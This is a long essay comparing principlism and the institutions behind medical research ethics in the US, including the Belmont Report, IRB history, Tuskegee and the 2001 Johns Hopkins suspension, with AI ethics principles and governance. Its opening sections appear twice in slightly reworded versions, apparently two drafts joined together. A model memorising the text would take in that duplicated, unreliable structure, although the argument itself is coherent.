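# The institutions that gave bioethical principles practical force, and their counterparts in AI development

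## Principlism and the claim about the institutions behind it

Principlism is an approach to medical ethics based on four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Two American ethicists, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, began developing it in 1975 and published it in 1979 as *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. In *Forty Years of the Four Principles*, Shea (2020), a critic of principlism, called it probably the most popular framework in biomedical ethics.

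In the United States, these principles exist alongside institutions that oversee research and medical care. Federal regulations govern research on people, and a committee normally has to approve a study before it starts. Hospitals have ethics committees, and some employ trained ethicists. States license doctors and can revoke their licences, and injured patients can sue.

Companies and public bodies have since published ethical principles for artificial intelligence, many of them similar to the medical ones. Sceptics often answer that medicine's principles worked because institutions supported them, and that AI development has few such institutions. They may be right, but their argument depends on a causal claim about medicine that people tend to assert without much checking.

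### The four principles at the bedside

Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), briefly defines four principles. Respect for autonomy means respecting the decision-making capacities of autonomous persons. Non-maleficence means not causing harm. Beneficence means providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs, and justice means distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly. Gillon (1994), in *Medical ethics*, distinguishes non-maleficence from beneficence by pointing out that we must avoid harming even people we have no duty to help.

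Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with another, and then somebody has to choose between them. Gillon, who did much to popularise the approach, acknowledges that it contains no method for choosing. The approach offers a common vocabulary and a set of considerations to review before deciding.

Beauchamp and Childress describe two ways to get from principles to a decision, specification and balancing. Specification turns a principle into a rule for a kind of case. Braus (2024), in *Compassionate Principlism*, quotes one of their examples, in which respect for autonomy becomes a rule that doctors follow the advance directives of patients who have since lost the capacity to decide. Balancing means reasoning about which norm should prevail when two conflict. It is mostly used for particular cases, and specification for policies.

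Suppose a competent adult is bleeding heavily and, as a Jehovah's Witness, refuses the transfusion most likely to save his life. Respect for autonomy is a reason to accept the refusal, while beneficence and non-maleficence seem to be reasons to override it. Macklin (2003), in *Applying the four principles*, finds Gillon's resolution compelling: the patient believes that accepting blood will deprive him of eternal salvation, so by his own values refusing does him more good than harm. Macklin then supposes that the patient has four children, a wife without a job and a small life insurance policy. If the doctor has to count harm to the family, the principles conflict again and the doctor must weigh them. Macklin still gives priority to the patient's own assessment, because doctors owe more to their patients than to anyone else. Specification matters too, because a rule about competent adults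 does not cover a two-year-old whose parents refuse blood. Beauchamp (2003), in *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics*, holds that doctors are morally required to overrule those parents.

Critics think this leaves too much open. According to Braus, K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert object that no moral theory ties the principles together, so they cannot generate clear rules for action. Shea argues that balancing needs a theory of what is good for people, which principlism lacks. I think the transfusion case supports Shea at least partly, because nothing in the four principles settles whether death or damnation is the worse harm.

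## Principlism and the claim about the institutions behind it

Principlism is an approach to medical ethics that reasons from four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Two American ethicists, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, began developing it in 1975 and published it in 1979 as *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Shea (2020), a critic of principlism, called it probably the most popular framework in biomedical ethics in *Forty Years of the Four Principles*.

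In the United States, these principles operate alongside several institutions. Federal regulations govern research on people, and a committee normally has to approve a study before it starts. Hospitals have ethics committees, and some employ trained ethicists. States license doctors and can revoke their licences, and injured patients can sue.

Companies and public bodies have since published ethical principles for artificial intelligence, many of them similar to the medical ones. Sceptics often answer that medicine's principles worked because institutions supported them, and that AI development has few comparable institutions. That may be right, but the argument relies on a causal claim about medicine, which also needs checking.

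### The four principles at the bedside

Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), defines respect for autonomy as respecting the decision-making capacities of autonomous persons, and non-maleficence as not causing harm. Beneficence means providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs, and justice means distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly. Non-maleficence is distinct from beneficence because, as Gillon points out in *Medical ethics* (1994), we must avoid harming even those people whom we have no duty to help.

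Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with another, and then someone has to choose between them. Gillon, a British doctor who did much to popularise the approach, acknowledges that it contains no method for choosing. It offers a common vocabulary and a set of considerations to review before deciding.

Beauchamp and Childress describe two ways of getting from principles to a decision. Specification turns a principle into a rule for a kind of case. In one of their examples, quoted in *Compassionate Principlism* (Braus 2024), respect for autonomy becomes a rule that doctors follow the advance directives of patients who have lost the capacity to decide. Balancing means reasoning about which norm should prevail when two conflict. It is used mostly for particular cases, and specification for policies.

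A competent adult who is a Jehovah's Witness is bleeding heavily and refuses the transfusion most likely to save his life. Respect for autonomy is a reason to accept his refusal, while beneficence and non-maleficence seem to be reasons to override it. Macklin (2003), in *Applying the four principles*, finds Gillon's resolution of this conflict compelling. Gillon argues that the patient believes he would lose eternal salvation by accepting blood, so by his own values refusing does him more good than harm. Macklin then supposes that the patient has four children, a wife without a job and a small life insurance policy. If the doctor has to count harm to the family, the principles conflict again and the doctor must weigh them. Macklin still gives priority to the patient's own assessment, because doctors owe more to their patients than to anyone else. Specification also matters here, because a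 rule about competent adults does not cover a two-year-old whose parents refuse blood. Beauchamp (2003), in *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics*, holds that doctors have a moral duty to overrule those parents.

Critics think this leaves too much open. According to Braus, K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert complain that no moral theory ties the principles together, so they cannot generate clear rules for action. Shea argues that balancing the principles requires a theory of what is good for people, which principlism lacks. The transfusion case supports this criticism, because the four principles do not settle whether death or damnation is the worse harm.

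Beauchamp himself answers that judgment is unavoidable in ethics, as it is in law. In the 1994 article, he lists what people can appeal to when principles conflict: a further principle, a procedure, a form of authority, balancing or specification. Institutions supply procedures and authorities, and specification typically happens through policy. One of his examples is a rule that doctors may enrol their own patients in their research only if they disclose the double role and any conflict of interest. People have to adopt such a rule and notice when a doctor breaks it. So principlism, on its co-author's account, leaves room for institutions, though this doesn't show how much they contributed in practice.

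### The Belmont Report

A government commission wrote a shorter list of principles. The National Research Act of 1974 created the National Commission and required it to identify the basic ethical principles for research on human subjects. Its eleven members included doctors, lawyers, ethicists and the president of the National Council of Negro Women. They produced the Belmont Report, dated April 1979, after four days of discussion in 1976 and monthly meetings over nearly four years.

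The report, which the US health department publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, opens by explaining why the Commission wanted principles. Researchers already had codes, starting with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, but the codes' rules often failed to cover complex situations, sometimes conflicted and were hard to interpret. The Commission therefore settled on three broader principles that people could use to formulate, criticise and interpret rules, and it attached a practice to each principle.

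Respect for persons means treating people as autonomous agents and protecting those whose autonomy is diminished. This principle leads to informed consent, which the Commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The Commission thought the ordinary medical standards of disclosure were too weak for research, because a volunteer takes on risks that no treatment requires and may want to know considerably more than a patient would.

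Beneficence is applied through the assessment of risks and benefits. The Commission's version of the principle combines the duty to do no harm with the duty to maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms, which Beauchamp and Childress keep separate. Reviewers should ask whether the study needs human subjects at all, reduce the risks to those the research requires, and check the investigator's estimates against known facts.

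The principle of justice requires that subjects be selected fairly. In the Tuskegee study, researchers followed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and kept effective treatment from them long after it became generally available. The Commission therefore wanted reviewers to ask whether investigators were choosing a group for reasons connected with the research problem, or because its members were easy to reach and manipulate.

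A committee can apply the Belmont Report's principles when it reads a consent form, questions a risk estimate or looks at a recruitment plan. But unlike most of the Commission's other reports, the Belmont Report contained no specific recommendations for administrative action. The Commission instead asked the department to adopt the whole report as a statement of policy. Federal regulations on human research already existed at the time.

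### Mittelstadt's four gaps

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compares AI development with medicine in detail. At least 84 initiatives had by then published ethical principles for AI, and a review had found many of them converging on principles close to the four used in medical ethics. The European Commission's expert group, for instance, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought this resemblance gave the documents some initial credibility but was misleading, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

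He begins with common aims and fiduciary duties. Doctors broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and professional codes and regulations give them a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests before their own. An AI developer has no equivalent of the patient. The people who build a system, use it and live with its decisions may want quite different things, and companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. Ethical decisions then become a competition between interests. In the Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019), he said that developers are often well-meaning but will often put commercial interests before public ones.

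Mittelstadt anticipates the objection that hospitals have budgets too and that private firms develop many new therapies. He replies that the similarity is superficial, because strict regulation keeps medical institutions from sacrificing patients to profit. He concedes a good deal here, because if regulation restrains commercial pressure, the shared aim may do less than the law to protect patients.

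Medicine and AI development also differ in their professional history and norms. Doctors have argued for centuries about what a good doctor does, and have revised their answers after failures. In its first code, in 1847, the American Medical Association told doctors to maximise benefit to patients in a paternalistic spirit; respect for autonomy gained ground later. AI developers come from many disciplines without a comparable shared history. They build systems in large teams, there may be no one who understands the whole system, and the harm may fall on people the developers never meet. The codes of the two big computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and theoretical compared with medicine's. AI principles therefore rely on words like "fairness" and "dignity", which people with different politics can accept because they interpret them differently.

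Principlism in medicine faces a similar problem. *Toward a Global Bioethics* (2025) describes a continuum along which more fully specified principles guide action better, but more people may legitimately reject them. However, Mittelstadt thinks medicine has a profession that is used to arguing over how to specify its principles.

His third point is that medicine also has proven methods for translating principles into practice. Doctors seldom reason explicitly from high-level principles. They follow institutional policies that already incorporate them, and professional societies, review committees and licensing boards deal with hard cases and misconduct. For AI, researchers have devised methods for building values into design, but have tried them mostly in universities. These methods bring values and affected people into the discussion, but they don't guarantee that the finished system will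 reflect those values or people's concerns. They also cost money, and a company in a hurry can drop them.

The last institution is legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the right to practise. The ACM and the IEEE can expel a member, but the member can still write software. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that codes of conduct had a discernible effect on unethical behaviour only where organisations embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them. He also cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues on the ACM's code. According to *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022), they gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software development and found no evidence that the code influenced their decisions.

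Mittelstadt does not treat medicine as a triumph. Principlism there, he concedes, "has not been an unqualified success", and professional standards have not entirely prevented negligence in clinics or in research. Yet he also attributes its influence to the four features that AI lacks, and for that he offers a comparison between two fields. Medicine differs from software in a great many ways. A comparison of this kind cannot isolate which feature mattered, and shared aims and a long history are not institutions anyway. (Some reject the premise that the context matters so much: *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* (2024) defends carrying the four principles over to AI because they express a morality common to all fields.)

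### What the claim could mean

"The principles worked because of the institutions" can mean at least three things, and they have different consequences for AI.

The claim can mean that institutions were necessary, and that without them the principles would have done little to change how doctors and researchers treat people. Evidence on codes of conduct suggests this, though most of it comes from outside medicine. A clear counterexample would be doctors who changed their conduct in response to the principles when nobody could make them. If institutions are necessary, AI principles will have little effect until someone builds institutions to apply them.

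The claim can mean that institutions were sufficient, so that once they existed the principles took effect. This is a much stronger claim, and Mittelstadt's concession is hard to reconcile with it. A review committee, for example, may meet on schedule and still approve consent forms that patients cannot understand. If institutions are necessary but not sufficient, AI developers could copy all of medicine's institutions and still fail to put their principles into practice.

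The claim can also mean that the institutions provided the protection credited to the principles. On this reading, regulations, committees and courts would have protected people about as well with a different list of principles, or with none. *A Critical History of Bioethics* (Evans, 2022) offers some support for it. In Evans's account, principlism spread because government agencies and hospitals needed an ethics that looked like rules. Officials could not be seen to impose their own values, and a few supposedly universal principles let them present a decision as simply weighing them. Doctors adapted easily because they already accepted beneficence and non-maleficence. Corrêa and colleagues, writing about AI, come close to the same view when they call bioethics a success because its debates turned into law.

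Evans explains why people adopted the principles, but this does not show that the principles had no effect once adopted. *Principled effects*, a chapter on Beauchamp and Childress's book, treats the book as fundamental to how doctors examine their own decisions and to how the law should deal with them. Committees need to know what to look for, and the Belmont Report told reviewers to ask who bears the burdens of research, a question that having a committee would not by itself raise. The order of events is also relevant, because several of the institutions are older than the principles.

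"Institution" covers very different things, from a federal regulation to a hospital committee that only gives advice. Five questions help to tell them apart, in medicine and in AI:

- Is it mandatory? A developer can sign a voluntary code at no cost and abandon it when it becomes expensive.
- Is it independent of those it judges? Reviewers whose salaries or careers depend on a project have a reason to approve it.
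- Does it act before harm occurs? A research review comes before the first volunteer enrols, a malpractice suit after someone is hurt.
- Can it stop the activity? A medical board can end a doctor's practice, while a computing association can only end a membership.
- Does anyone check that it works? A committee can hold meetings and file minutes for decades without anyone measuring whether patients or research subjects are safer for it.

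## Did the principles or the institutions come first

From 1953, researchers at the federal government's research hospital had to submit some experiments to a committee. That was 26 years before the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* appeared. In 1966 the government also began requiring committee review at the universities and hospitals it funded. Historians agree on the order of the main events, but not on what caused what.

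| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1953 | The National Institutes of Health introduces committee review at its Clinical Center |
| February 1966 | The Public Health Service makes committee review a condition of its research grants |
| June 1966 | Henry Beecher publishes 22 examples of ethically doubtful experiments |
| July 1972 | A newspaper story exposes the Tuskegee study |
| May 1974 | The health department issues regulations on research with human subjects |
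| July 1974 | Congress passes the National Research Act, which creates the National Commission |
| 1979 | The government publishes the Belmont Report; Beauchamp and Childress publish their book |
| January 1981 | The health department and the Food and Drug Administration issue revised rules |
| June 1991 | Federal agencies adopt the Common Rule |

An American tribunal at Nuremberg had already issued ten rules for experiments on people in 1947, and the World Medical Association had adopted its Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. Neither code had the force of law in the United States.

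### Why officials chose committees

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main agency for medical research, opened the Clinical Center in 1953. Researchers had traditionally decided for themselves when to start a study and whom to recruit, according to *Clinical Bioethics at NIH*. The new hospital took in healthy volunteers as well as patients. Most of the volunteers belonged to religious sects and served out of duty to their faith. Officials had to decide how much risk these volunteers should run and how much to tell them.

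*The Public Health Service Guidelines Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972) reconstructs what happened next from documents and interviews with the officials. Under rules dated 17 November 1953, a committee reviewed every project that used healthy volunteers. It reviewed projects on sick patients only if someone referred them as unusually hazardous or as departing from accepted practice, because officials thought it intrusive for an administrative body to come between doctor and patient. Researchers had to explain the study to every subject and get written consent where the hazard was unusual. Stark's *Behind Closed Doors* traces the way today's review boards deliberate back to this campus.

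The 1953 rules did not apply to outside researchers with NIH grants. In the late 1950s officials considered holding these researchers to the Nuremberg Code, or something like it. They gave up, largely because they could not devise one code to fit the whole range of biomedical research. Few institutions had rules of their own. Of the 52 departments of medicine that answered a 1962 survey funded by NIH, nine had a document on procedure, and only two of those documents applied to clinical research in general.

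In 1963 two doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained. The Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, had partly funded the study. At a meeting of the Service's advisory council in 1965, one participant warned that the Service would "look pretty bad" in court because it had no procedure for finding out about such cases. James Shannon, the director of NIH, was also concerned about a university surgeon who had transplanted an animal kidney into a patient without consulting any colleagues.

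Shannon had already asked his staff to study the problem. They reported in 1964 that the profession had no generally accepted code for clinical research, and they advised NIH against writing one because a federal code would probably hold research back. Shannon found this unsatisfactory and proposed a procedure instead, in which the researcher's colleagues would have to examine the plan first. Dael Wolfle, a member of the advisory council, later explained that the council agreed because national rules would be either so vague that they needed constant interpretation or so specific that they had to anticipate every kind of study.

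The Surgeon General, who headed the Service, issued the policy on 8 February 1966. *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966) made grants conditional on prior review by a committee of the researcher's "institutional associates". The committee had to consider the rights and welfare of the subjects, the methods of obtaining consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits. A revision in July barred anyone with a vested interest in the project from the committee. According to Frankel, institutions did not have to adopt any particular ethical principles, as long as their procedures conformed to the policy.

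So officials turned to committees partly because they had failed to agree on a code. AI has developed in the opposite order, with many published principles but very little compulsory review. The 1966 policy did have ethical content, though. It included consent and the weighing of risk against benefit, two of the three practices that the National Commission later attached to its principles. The third, fair selection of subjects, does not appear in the policy.

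### Beecher and Tuskegee

The advisory council passed its resolution in December 1965, and the policy came out four months before Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published his June 1966 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The article described 22 studies, many of whose subjects had never had the risks properly explained to them. Popular histories often credit Beecher with the policy, and *The Establishment of Institutional Review Boards in the U.S. Background History* (Schneider, 2005) calls it the direct result of his exposé, but the dates make this doubtful. Beecher had given a talk on the subject in March 1965, which may have added to the pressure, but Shannon's staff had been at work for a year by then. His proposed remedy also relied on journal editors, who would consider consent and risk before agreeing to publish, and did not involve committees.

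The Tuskegee study is a harder case for anyone who credits the institutions. The Public Health Service had been running it since 1932 on hundreds of men in Alabama, and its researchers sometimes stopped other doctors from treating them. The February 1966 policy covered only outside institutions with grants, but the Surgeon General extended similar requirements to the Service's own research in October 1967, according to ACHRE, the federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. The Tuskegee study continued for almost five more years and ended after Jean Heller reported it in the press in July 1972.

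Several senators responded with bills. Hubert Humphrey wanted a separate federal agency to regulate human experiments as the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates the stock market. Congress instead created the National Commission, which could only make recommendations to the health department and was limited to four years (Stevens 2014, *The History of Bioethics*). Jay Katz, a law professor who had served on the official Tuskegee panel, called the rejection of a permanent national board a "subterfuge" that kept decisions about research out of public view.

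If Katz was right, the Belmont Report exists partly because of a political compromise in which Congress declined to create a regulator and then asked for principles. The department had already turned its grant policy into regulations in May 1974, two months before the Act and almost two years before the commissioners met to discuss which principles to adopt.

Tuskegee did not start bioethics either. The field's first two research institutes, the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, opened in 1969 and 1971, before the study was exposed in 1972. Stevens warns against assuming that the scandals produced the field just because they came first, and the same caution applies to assuming that the principles produced whatever followed them.

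### What the Belmont Report changed

The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) describes the 1981 rules as a response to the Belmont Report. *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) examines how officials arrived at the rules and reaches a different conclusion.

On their account, the main task was to reconcile two agencies. The health department reviewed research before paying for it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversaw drug trials whoever paid. The FDA proposed its own standards for review boards in August 1978. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects (1978) criticised the proposal in a separate report on how the boards were performing, and the FDA withdrew it. A year later the FDA proposed a version that matched the department's rules. The department wanted to exempt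 surveys and other studies with almost no risk. Nagai and colleagues conclude that the Belmont Report did not shape the basic sections of the rules that both agencies issued in January 1981.

This account is more convincing than the Institute of Medicine's brief remark because it explains what the officials were trying to do, but it may go slightly too far. The 1981 rules told review boards to check that subjects were selected equitably, which the 1966 policy had not done, and the Belmont Report derives fair selection from the principle of justice. The requirement most likely came from the Commission's report on review boards, which went to the President in the same month as the Belmont Report. If so, the commissioners' thinking about justice did reach the regulations, though through a different document.

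The people who produced the Belmont Report disagree about its influence. In interviews recorded for its 25th anniversary, five of them said it had affected federal regulations: the theologians Albert Jonsen and LeRoy Walters, the physician Duane Alexander, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin and the NIH liaison Charles McCarthy. Four others saw it as a general moral framework with little bearing on particular rules: the physician Robert Levine, the staff director Michael Yesley, his assistant director Barbara Mishkin and Tom Beauchamp. Beauchamp's doubt deserves some weight because he had revised the draft and co-written the best-known book on the principles, and so had good reason to claim more for them.

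The two camps may have been thinking of different regulations. Walters had gene therapy in mind, and Nagai and colleagues agree that the principles clearly influenced its regulation. In 1977 the National Commission applied its three principles to research on children and recommended a national public review for studies that a local board could not settle. In 1982 its successor, the President's Commission, proposed that an existing NIH committee on recombinant DNA conduct such reviews for gene therapy. That committee set up a working group that included Walters and a former member of the National Commission.

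The group's guidance listed seven questions for anyone proposing a trial, covering the disease, alternative treatments, likely harms, likely benefits, fairness in selecting patients, consent from patients or their parents, and medical privacy. NIH approved the first trial under this system in July 1990, for patients with an inherited enzyme deficiency.

Gene therapy differed from ordinary clinical research in two ways that probably mattered. It had no established rules, so officials could write new ones, and some of the people who wrote the guidance had worked on the principles. When officials amended the rules for ordinary clinical research in 1981, the approach of those rules was already set. The principles seem to have had the most influence where an institution was still deciding what to ask.

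In 1991, a decade after the President's Commission proposed a shared policy, 16 federal departments and agencies agreed on the Common Rule. By then, its drafters had connected the protection of vulnerable groups with the Belmont principles, but the rule's core was the health department's 1981 regulation.

### Why the state wanted a short list

If officials could run a review system without the principles, why did they embrace them? Evans, a sociologist, begins his answer in the 1960s, when scientists and theologians were arguing in public about what genetic engineering and organ transplants ought to be for. Scientists feared that Congress would decide directly which experiments to allow. Once the government became the main audience, he argues, the debate shifted from what the goals should be to whether a procedure served a few goals that everyone supposedly shared. The theologians, who wanted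 to discuss the goals, largely dropped out.

Evans thinks this suited American officials in particular. He cites the historian Theodore Porter's observation that other countries trust officials' judgement, whereas Americans expect officials to follow rules. An NIH director who announced a policy based on personal moral beliefs would cause an outcry, but weighing a few fixed principles looks like a cost-benefit analysis. Evans's general lesson, in *What is Bioethics?*, is that arguments in bioethics do not win simply by being better, because what counts as a good argument depends on who needs it.

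The drafting of the Belmont Report is at least consistent with this. At a conference in February 1976, the commissioner Karen Lebacqz proposed seven principles, and Toulmin suggested an eighth. Joseph Brady, another commissioner, reduced them to three. Jonsen later wrote that policy-makers wanted something "clear and simple" to justify regulating research, and that the principles provided it. But committees shorten lists for many reasons, and a list of eight values would also have looked impersonal.

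A bigger difficulty for Evans's theory is that federal officials didn't need a list of principles in 1966. Shannon and his colleagues avoided imposing their own values by leaving decisions to local committees. The theory therefore explains why principlism beat rival kinds of ethics in the 1970s better than it explains why the review system exists.

Doctors and scientists had little objection to the content of the principles. Evans argues that the quarrel was mainly over who would have discretion in applying them. The hearings on a national commission support him. According to Stevens, the historian David Rothman found that surgeons, geneticists and psychiatrists stubbornly opposed the proposal because they did not want outsiders involved in medical decisions.

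Charles Rosenberg, a historian of medicine, made a related point about bioethics as a whole in Dædalus' *Bioethics and Beyond* (1999). He wrote that bioethics won acceptance by taking up residence "in the belly of the medical whale". It began as a protest against abuses and became part of the system it criticised, with its own university chairs, committees and consent forms. Its criticism helped to keep that system going by reassuring people that someone was looking after the ethics. Rosenberg did not deny that bioethics had changed clinical practice, and he set out its defenders' view that review boards and research guidelines constrain what doctors can do. An AI developer's ethics team could likewise both criticise the developer and help to sustain it.

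### From the laboratory to the bedside

All this concerns research, but most patients never take part in a study, and the four principles are supposed to guide ordinary care too. According to Rothman, research and ordinary care came together between 1966 and 1976, when the new rules for the laboratory "permeated the examining room" and reduced the individual doctor's freedom to decide.

One of his main examples concerns medical treatment rather than experiments. In 1969 the parents of a baby with Down syndrome at Johns Hopkins Hospital refused permission for an operation to correct a blocked intestine. Staff left the baby in a corner of the nursery, where it starved to death over 15 days. Several doctors there thought the case was not so unusual, but others on the staff were disturbed enough to raise it outside the hospital. A film about it caused so much anger that the hospital's directors,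 like the officials at NIH, turned to a committee, promising an interdisciplinary board to advise on difficult cases.

Changes in the law contributed to this shift. In 1973 the Supreme Court's abortion decision in *Roe v. Wade* strengthened the case for letting parents decide, while a new federal ban on discrimination against disabled people gave the newborn a legal claim of its own. Rothman concludes that by the middle of the decade doctors no longer decided such cases alone.

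Rothman's "new rules" predate principlism, although Evans equates the two. Rothman's decade ends in 1976, when the commissioners had only just begun to discuss their principles and Beauchamp and Childress's book was three years away. The practices that could have spread from laboratory to bedside by then were those of 1966: outside scrutiny of the doctor's judgement and documented consent. Hospitals had already begun to accept both when the principles reached them. The principles therefore cannot have started the change, but they may well have made it permanent by giving staff a way to explain it.

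### The three versions of the claim

This history mostly supports the view that principles achieve little without institutions. From 1947 to 1966 American researchers had the Nuremberg Code but nobody to enforce it. Katz thought the code "was relegated to history almost as soon as it was born". The 1962 survey found hardly any local procedures, and Beecher collected his examples from experiments conducted after 1945. This evidence has a weakness, though, because American doctors tended to regard the code as a response to Nazi crimes, with little relevance to themselves, and they might have taken more notice of principles addressed to them.

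It is much harder to believe that institutions alone were enough. The Public Health Service already required review while its own researchers were still watching men in Alabama go untreated. This shows only that a review system could fail before the principles were published. Whether review and published principles together would have done better depends on how review boards have performed since 1979.

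The third possibility is that the institutions provided the protection credited to the principles. This looks largely correct for consent and risk, because the government was already demanding review of both in 1966, 13 years before the Belmont Report. It looks wrong, or at least incomplete, for fairness, because nobody told the review committees of 1966 to ask why a researcher had chosen poor Black men, or elderly patients in a Brooklyn hospital. The National Commission introduced that question later.

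Even for consent, the institutions were applying existing ideas. Consent is the first rule of the Nuremberg Code, and the scientists who judged NIH grant applications in the 1950s mostly belonged to professions with codes of their own. Committees always had some ethical ideas to work from, so the history shows that they could start without this particular list, but not what they would have achieved with no ethical ideas at all.

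### What the principles added

The principles' clearest contribution is a common vocabulary. A review board, a hospital ethics committee and a government commission can all describe a problem in the same few terms, although they deal with very different cases. The terms are also easy to teach. Evans mentions a standard textbook for ethics consultants that comes with a pocket card showing a table built around the four principles.

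The principles also supplied reasons for the rules. In 1966 a researcher who asked why a committee had to approve a study could learn little from the Surgeon General's order except that the grant depended on approval. After 1979 people could use a published argument to criticise a rule or extend it to unforeseen cases. The seven questions about gene therapy are one example. An earlier one dates from August 1975, when the department issued rules on research involving fetuses and pregnant women. By then the National Commission had offered three principles for use until it finished its work: to minimise harm, to treat people fairly, and to respect them by requiring informed consent.

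Stevens and Evans both stress that the vocabulary made some questions easier to ask and others harder, especially whether a line of research should go ahead at all. The law professor George Annas complained that the National Commission had taken for granted that research is good, that experiments almost never do harm, and that review boards dominated by researchers can protect research subjects.

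## Research regulation in medicine and binding law on AI developers

American law has no general rule requiring a committee to approve experiments on people. University researchers mostly need approval because their universities take federal money, and drug companies need it to get permission to sell their drugs. Research that involves neither can often go ahead without review. Binding law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is much newer, and its force does not depend on grants or permission to sell.

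### How a grant becomes a legal duty

Under the Public Health Service Act, an institution that wants money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for research on people must first give an assurance, a written commitment to follow the research rules, including review by a board. An official with the power to bind the institution signs it, and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which HHS created in 2000, approves it. OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement* reports 12,533 active assurances in February 2025. The other agencies that follow the Common Rule accept the same document, so a university can sign one assurance for all of them and renew it every five years.

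According to OHRP's *DCO Activity Data*, the signature binds the institution's officials, review boards, researchers and all other employees whenever the institution does research that HHS supports. The 2017 terms in OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects* also require the institution to give its boards enough staff. It must promptly report certain events, including unanticipated risks to subjects, serious or continuing breaches of the rules, and any decision by a board to withdraw its approval.

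Each study then needs its own approval. The University of Iowa's *NIH Reminder of Requirement for Certification of IRB Approval* (2026) relays NIH's warning that no study the agency supports may start until an IRB has approved it, unless the rules exempt it. NIH can award the grant earlier, but bars any work on human subjects until it has accepted proof of approval.

OHRP relies heavily on institutions to investigate themselves. According to HHS, when OHRP receives a substantial written allegation, it asks the institution to investigate and report back, then decides whether to act. It can also visit the institution, demand changes, and restrict or suspend its assurance. The Institute of Medicine noted in 2001 that a suspension effectively stops all research that needs a board's review. The penalty therefore falls on colleagues who had nothing to do with the offending study, which gives them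 and their deans a reason to care how well the board works.

### The suspension at Johns Hopkins

Ellen Roche, a healthy laboratory technician, volunteered for a Johns Hopkins study of how deep breaths relax the airways. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002), she went into intensive care on 9 May 2001, five days after inhaling the chemical hexamethonium, and died on 2 June. Five staff from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), three outside experts and an FDA official inspected the university from 16 to 18 July. OHRP suspended the university's assurance the next day.

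OHRP's *Human Subjects Protections Under Multiple Project Assurance (MPA) M-1011* (2001), the letter announcing the suspension, describes failures by both the researchers and the board. Both missed published evidence linking hexamethonium to lung damage that a routine database search would have found. The FDA had never approved the chemical for inhalation, and the supplier had labelled it for laboratory use only, which the board did not know. The consent form called it a "medication" and did not mention possible lung damage. The first volunteer to inhale it had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. The researchers gave it to more volunteers before those symptoms had cleared and before telling the board.

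The inspectors also read the files of more than 60 other studies and listened to recordings of two board meetings. They found that the boards never discussed most new proposals at a full meeting, and that the medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. OHRP thought the medical school had too much research for two boards to handle.

The suspension covered the medical and nursing schools, the main hospital and four other institutions. They had to stop enrolling people in federally supported studies immediately, and could continue with existing volunteers only where that served the volunteer's interests. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*, drawing on the Baltimore Sun, reported that the suspension affected 2,400 studies and at least 15,000 patients and volunteers. The News-Letter also reported about 2,400 studies. OHRP's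 letter gave no count, but it gave the university until 10 August to supply a list.

Hopkins officials were furious. They called the suspension regulatory excess and pointed out that tens of thousands of people had taken part in the university's research without another death. On 22 July OHRP let studies with minimal risk resume, but riskier ones needed a new review. To end the suspension completely, the university had to produce plans to set up more boards, train its researchers and board members, and have a full board consider every study that did not qualify for a shorter review.

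The officials were right to be concerned about patients in well-run trials. But the fault lay in the system that approved nearly all the studies, and stopping only the hexamethonium study would have left that system unchanged. The case also shows why a university takes OHRP seriously. Hopkins had received $419 million from NIH the previous year, more than any other medical school, and $277 million of that was for research on people.

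The case is less reassuring about prevention. OHRP had written to Hopkins on 3 October 2000 about some of the same problems, including superficial yearly reviews and board members with conflicts of interest, and the research had continued. Hopkins already had an assurance, was subject to federal rules, and had a board that approved the study. The inspectors credited the board's members with a sincere commitment to protecting subjects, but the board seems to have lacked time, information and a thorough knowledge of the rules. This suggests that institutions are not sufficient just because they exist.

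### The FDA and the research nobody has to review

A company that pays for its own trials has no grant to lose, but it usually needs the FDA's permission to sell the drug or device it is testing. Under FDA regulations, a drug trial that requires the agency's clearance cannot begin until a review board approves it. The agency may also, but need not, refuse to consider data from a trial that no board reviewed, and few companies would pay for a large trial knowing that the agency might disregard the results.

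The FDA can also intervene earlier, through what the Institute of Medicine describes as "clinical holds", which stop all or part of an institution's research. The agency influences research abroad too, because a company that wants to use a foreign trial to support an American application generally has to show that an independent ethics committee reviewed the trial.

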